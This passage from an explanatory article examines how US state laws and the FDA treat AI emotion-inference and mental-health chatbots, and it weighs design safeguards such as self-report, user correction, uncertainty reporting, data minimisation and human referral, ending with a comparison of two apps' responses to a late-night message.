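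Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, note-taking and analysing anonymised data on clients' progress, if they take full responsibility. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must receive written notice of the AI's purpose and agree to its use. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, which could cover many chatbots. But it exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and it doesn't specify whether a chatbot that tracks mood can qualify.

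The law may therefore prevent one of the safer uses of emotion inference while allowing a riskier one. An Illinois psychologist, who could reject a wrong label, probably couldn't use the session feedback that Lalk and colleagues propose. A self-help app that qualified for the exemption could score the same client's messages with nobody checking the results. The case for the strict rule is that a busy therapist might accept the software's labels without checking them, as participants in the skin-conductance experiment did.

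Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) describes laws in other states. Utah's 2025 law allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts the sale of what users tell them. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies need some way to notice those users, so the law effectively requires a limited form of detection. The Illinois limit on therapists, by contrast, has no exception for emergencies.

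### When an app becomes a medical device

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats an app as a medical device depends largely on what the company intends it to do. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes digital mental-health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The agency has a long-standing policy of not enforcing device rules for low-risk products that only promote general wellness, such as relaxation apps.

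The same valence score could therefore be treated as a wellness feature or a medical one, depending on what the company claims. A company that sells it as a way to "reflect on your day" has a good argument that it is a wellness feature. If the company says the score detects depression, it is making a medical claim. This encourages companies to make vaguer claims, but users in distress may rely on the score just as much. The FDA does not regulate most AI mental-health tools, according to *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* from Becker's Behavioral Health.

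On 6 November 2025, the FDA's advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. They saw wider access to care as a benefit and suggested that such a device could analyse voice, facial expressions and physical activity. They also worried that it could miss cues a human therapist would notice.

Current research on emotion inference would fall short of their advice on evidence in several ways. They wanted studies to count false negatives and adverse events, and to recruit participants who resemble real patients. They doubted that people on a waiting list make a good comparison group. For devices that work without a clinician, they wanted high-quality, independent trials over a substantial period. They were more comfortable with such devices for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression.

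This advice was not regulation, and it left out many of the chatbots people use because the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). According to *Paranoid Android*, by the law firm AGG, a key question from the meeting was whether mental-health chatbots should be regulated as devices at all.

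Clinicians will meet patients who use these chatbots regardless of what regulators decide. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* has guidance on raising the subject. A therapist could usefully ask whether an app has told the patient how they feel, since the patient may have accepted a label worth examining.

### Giving users authority over the inference

Developers can limit emotion inference even where the law doesn't. In *Beyond Detection*, a paper for the 2026 Graphics Interface conference, Chen and Zhao argue that digital mental-health research has focused too much on predicting people's states and too little on helping people interpret them. They propose combining users' reports, behavior and physiological data without treating any of these as the correct answer. If a user reports feeling calm while their watch records a racing heart, the app should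 keep both facts and help the user interpret the difference, rather than average them into "slightly anxious".

They propose two mechanisms, algorithmic veto power and graceful degradation. Algorithmic veto power lets users confirm, change or reject an inference and restrict what the app does with it. This gives users more control than an explanation does, because a user may understand why an app labelled them angry and still be unable to stop it acting on the label. Graceful degradation means the app keeps helping when a user withdraws access to some data. For example, a user who turned off the microphone could still use the exercises and answer check-in questions.

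The argument fits the evidence on how poorly single signals identify emotions, but nobody has shown that this design improves anyone's health. Chen and Zhao based the argument on 24 studies that they chose partly for their relevance to its ideas, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. They describe the framework as a vocabulary for future research, not a set of tested mechanisms.

Treating all signals as partial also shouldn't mean giving a watch and its wearer equal weight on whether the wearer feels sad.

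### Five safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to ask users how they feel, as the stress-management chatbot in *MEM-STRESS* does. This avoids the errors of inference and makes clear where the number came from. Its main cost is that people don't always answer, and they may be least likely to answer on their worst days. Suppose a user's valence is 0.4 on 20 days and −0.6 on another 10, and they skip the question on all the bad days. The app's average would be 0.4, but the true average is

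(20 × 0.4 + 10 × −0.6) ÷ 30 = 0.07

An app should show missing days as gaps rather than draw a smooth line through them. Questions about feelings work less well for people who have alexithymia or are hiding how they feel.

If an app infers an emotion, it can show the result and let the user correct it. It should ask for the user's own rating first so that the label doesn't influence the answer, though this adds a step. The user's power to correct labels also needs a limit in emergencies, because a user who rejects the label "at risk of suicide" may be right or may not want anyone to interfere. The app could correct its record and still keep a crisis line visible.

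A third option is to report uncertainty. PAIR's average error for valence, 1.2 points on its scale from 1 to 9, equals 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. An app with similar errors that estimated −0.3 could accurately report only that the user might feel anything from neutral to quite bad, and larger errors would still be common. It could also give no score, as Kintsugi's voice software did for about a fifth of the people in its test. The people left without a result may be those whose speech or writing is least like the training data. Developers also need to test whether the program is more accurate when its confidence is higher.

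An app that keeps no lasting emotional profile protects users if someone steals or buys the company's data, provided the company also deletes the conversations. But without a history, the app can't detect a user's month-long decline or how that person tends to use the rating scale. A compromise would be to keep only the ratings users enter themselves, store them on the user's device, and let the user decide whether to share them with a therapist.

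The last safeguard is to send serious cases to a person. The FDA's advisers suggested a button that would connect a patient to more help with a single tap, and a plan that the patient and clinician agree in advance. A button doesn't depend on emotion inference, but it does depend on the user pressing it. Automatic referral could reach people who don't, but it takes a lot of staff time when the risk is rare. The imaginary suicide detector with a million users produced 51,275 alerts, of which 1,350 were correct. If a trained person spent ten minutes on each alert, the work would take

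51,275 ÷ 6 = about 8,500 hours

or a little over six hours for each person at risk. That may well be worth paying for, but a company that promises human review without hiring enough people would leave users waiting.

### One message, two apps

At two in the morning, a user types, "Can't sleep again. I'm fine, just tired of everything." "Tired of everything" could mean exhaustion after a hard week or hint at suicidal thoughts.

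The first app scores the message at −0.3 for valence and −0.6 for arousal. It offers help only when valence falls below −0.4, so it suggests a sleep exercise instead and saves the score. If its errors are like PAIR's and follow a bell curve around the estimate, there is about a 40% chance that the user's own rating would have been below the threshold. Even a perfect valence score would not show whether the user is suicidal, which is the more urgent question.

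The second app replies that it isn't sure what "tired of everything" means, asks what has been happening, and asks directly whether the user is thinking about ending their life. It doesn't calculate a score, and it keeps a button for a crisis line on the screen throughout.

If the user answers that their father died on Tuesday, that they aren't suicidal, and that they just want to sleep, the app can respond to their grief. If they say they are having suicidal thoughts, it can offer to connect them to a person immediately. If they close the app, it should record the question as unanswered rather than record that they were fine.

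Asking also has drawbacks. A user who meant only that they had worked too hard may find a question about suicide alarming or irritating, and may write less openly next time. Someone in danger may lie when asked. No trial has compared these two designs, so the advantage of asking is a reasonable inference from weaker evidence, such as PAIR users' comments about what made them feel understood.

The law would not reliably favour the better design. Neither app is an emotion recognition system under the EU's definition, because both use only typed words. In the United States, either could avoid the device rules by making only low-risk wellness claims. An Illinois psychologist could not offer clients either app, because the first detects emotions and the second holds a therapeutic conversation. The psychologist could use a simple form that passes on the client's own answers, but it would help a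 client at two in the morning only if someone were awake to read it.
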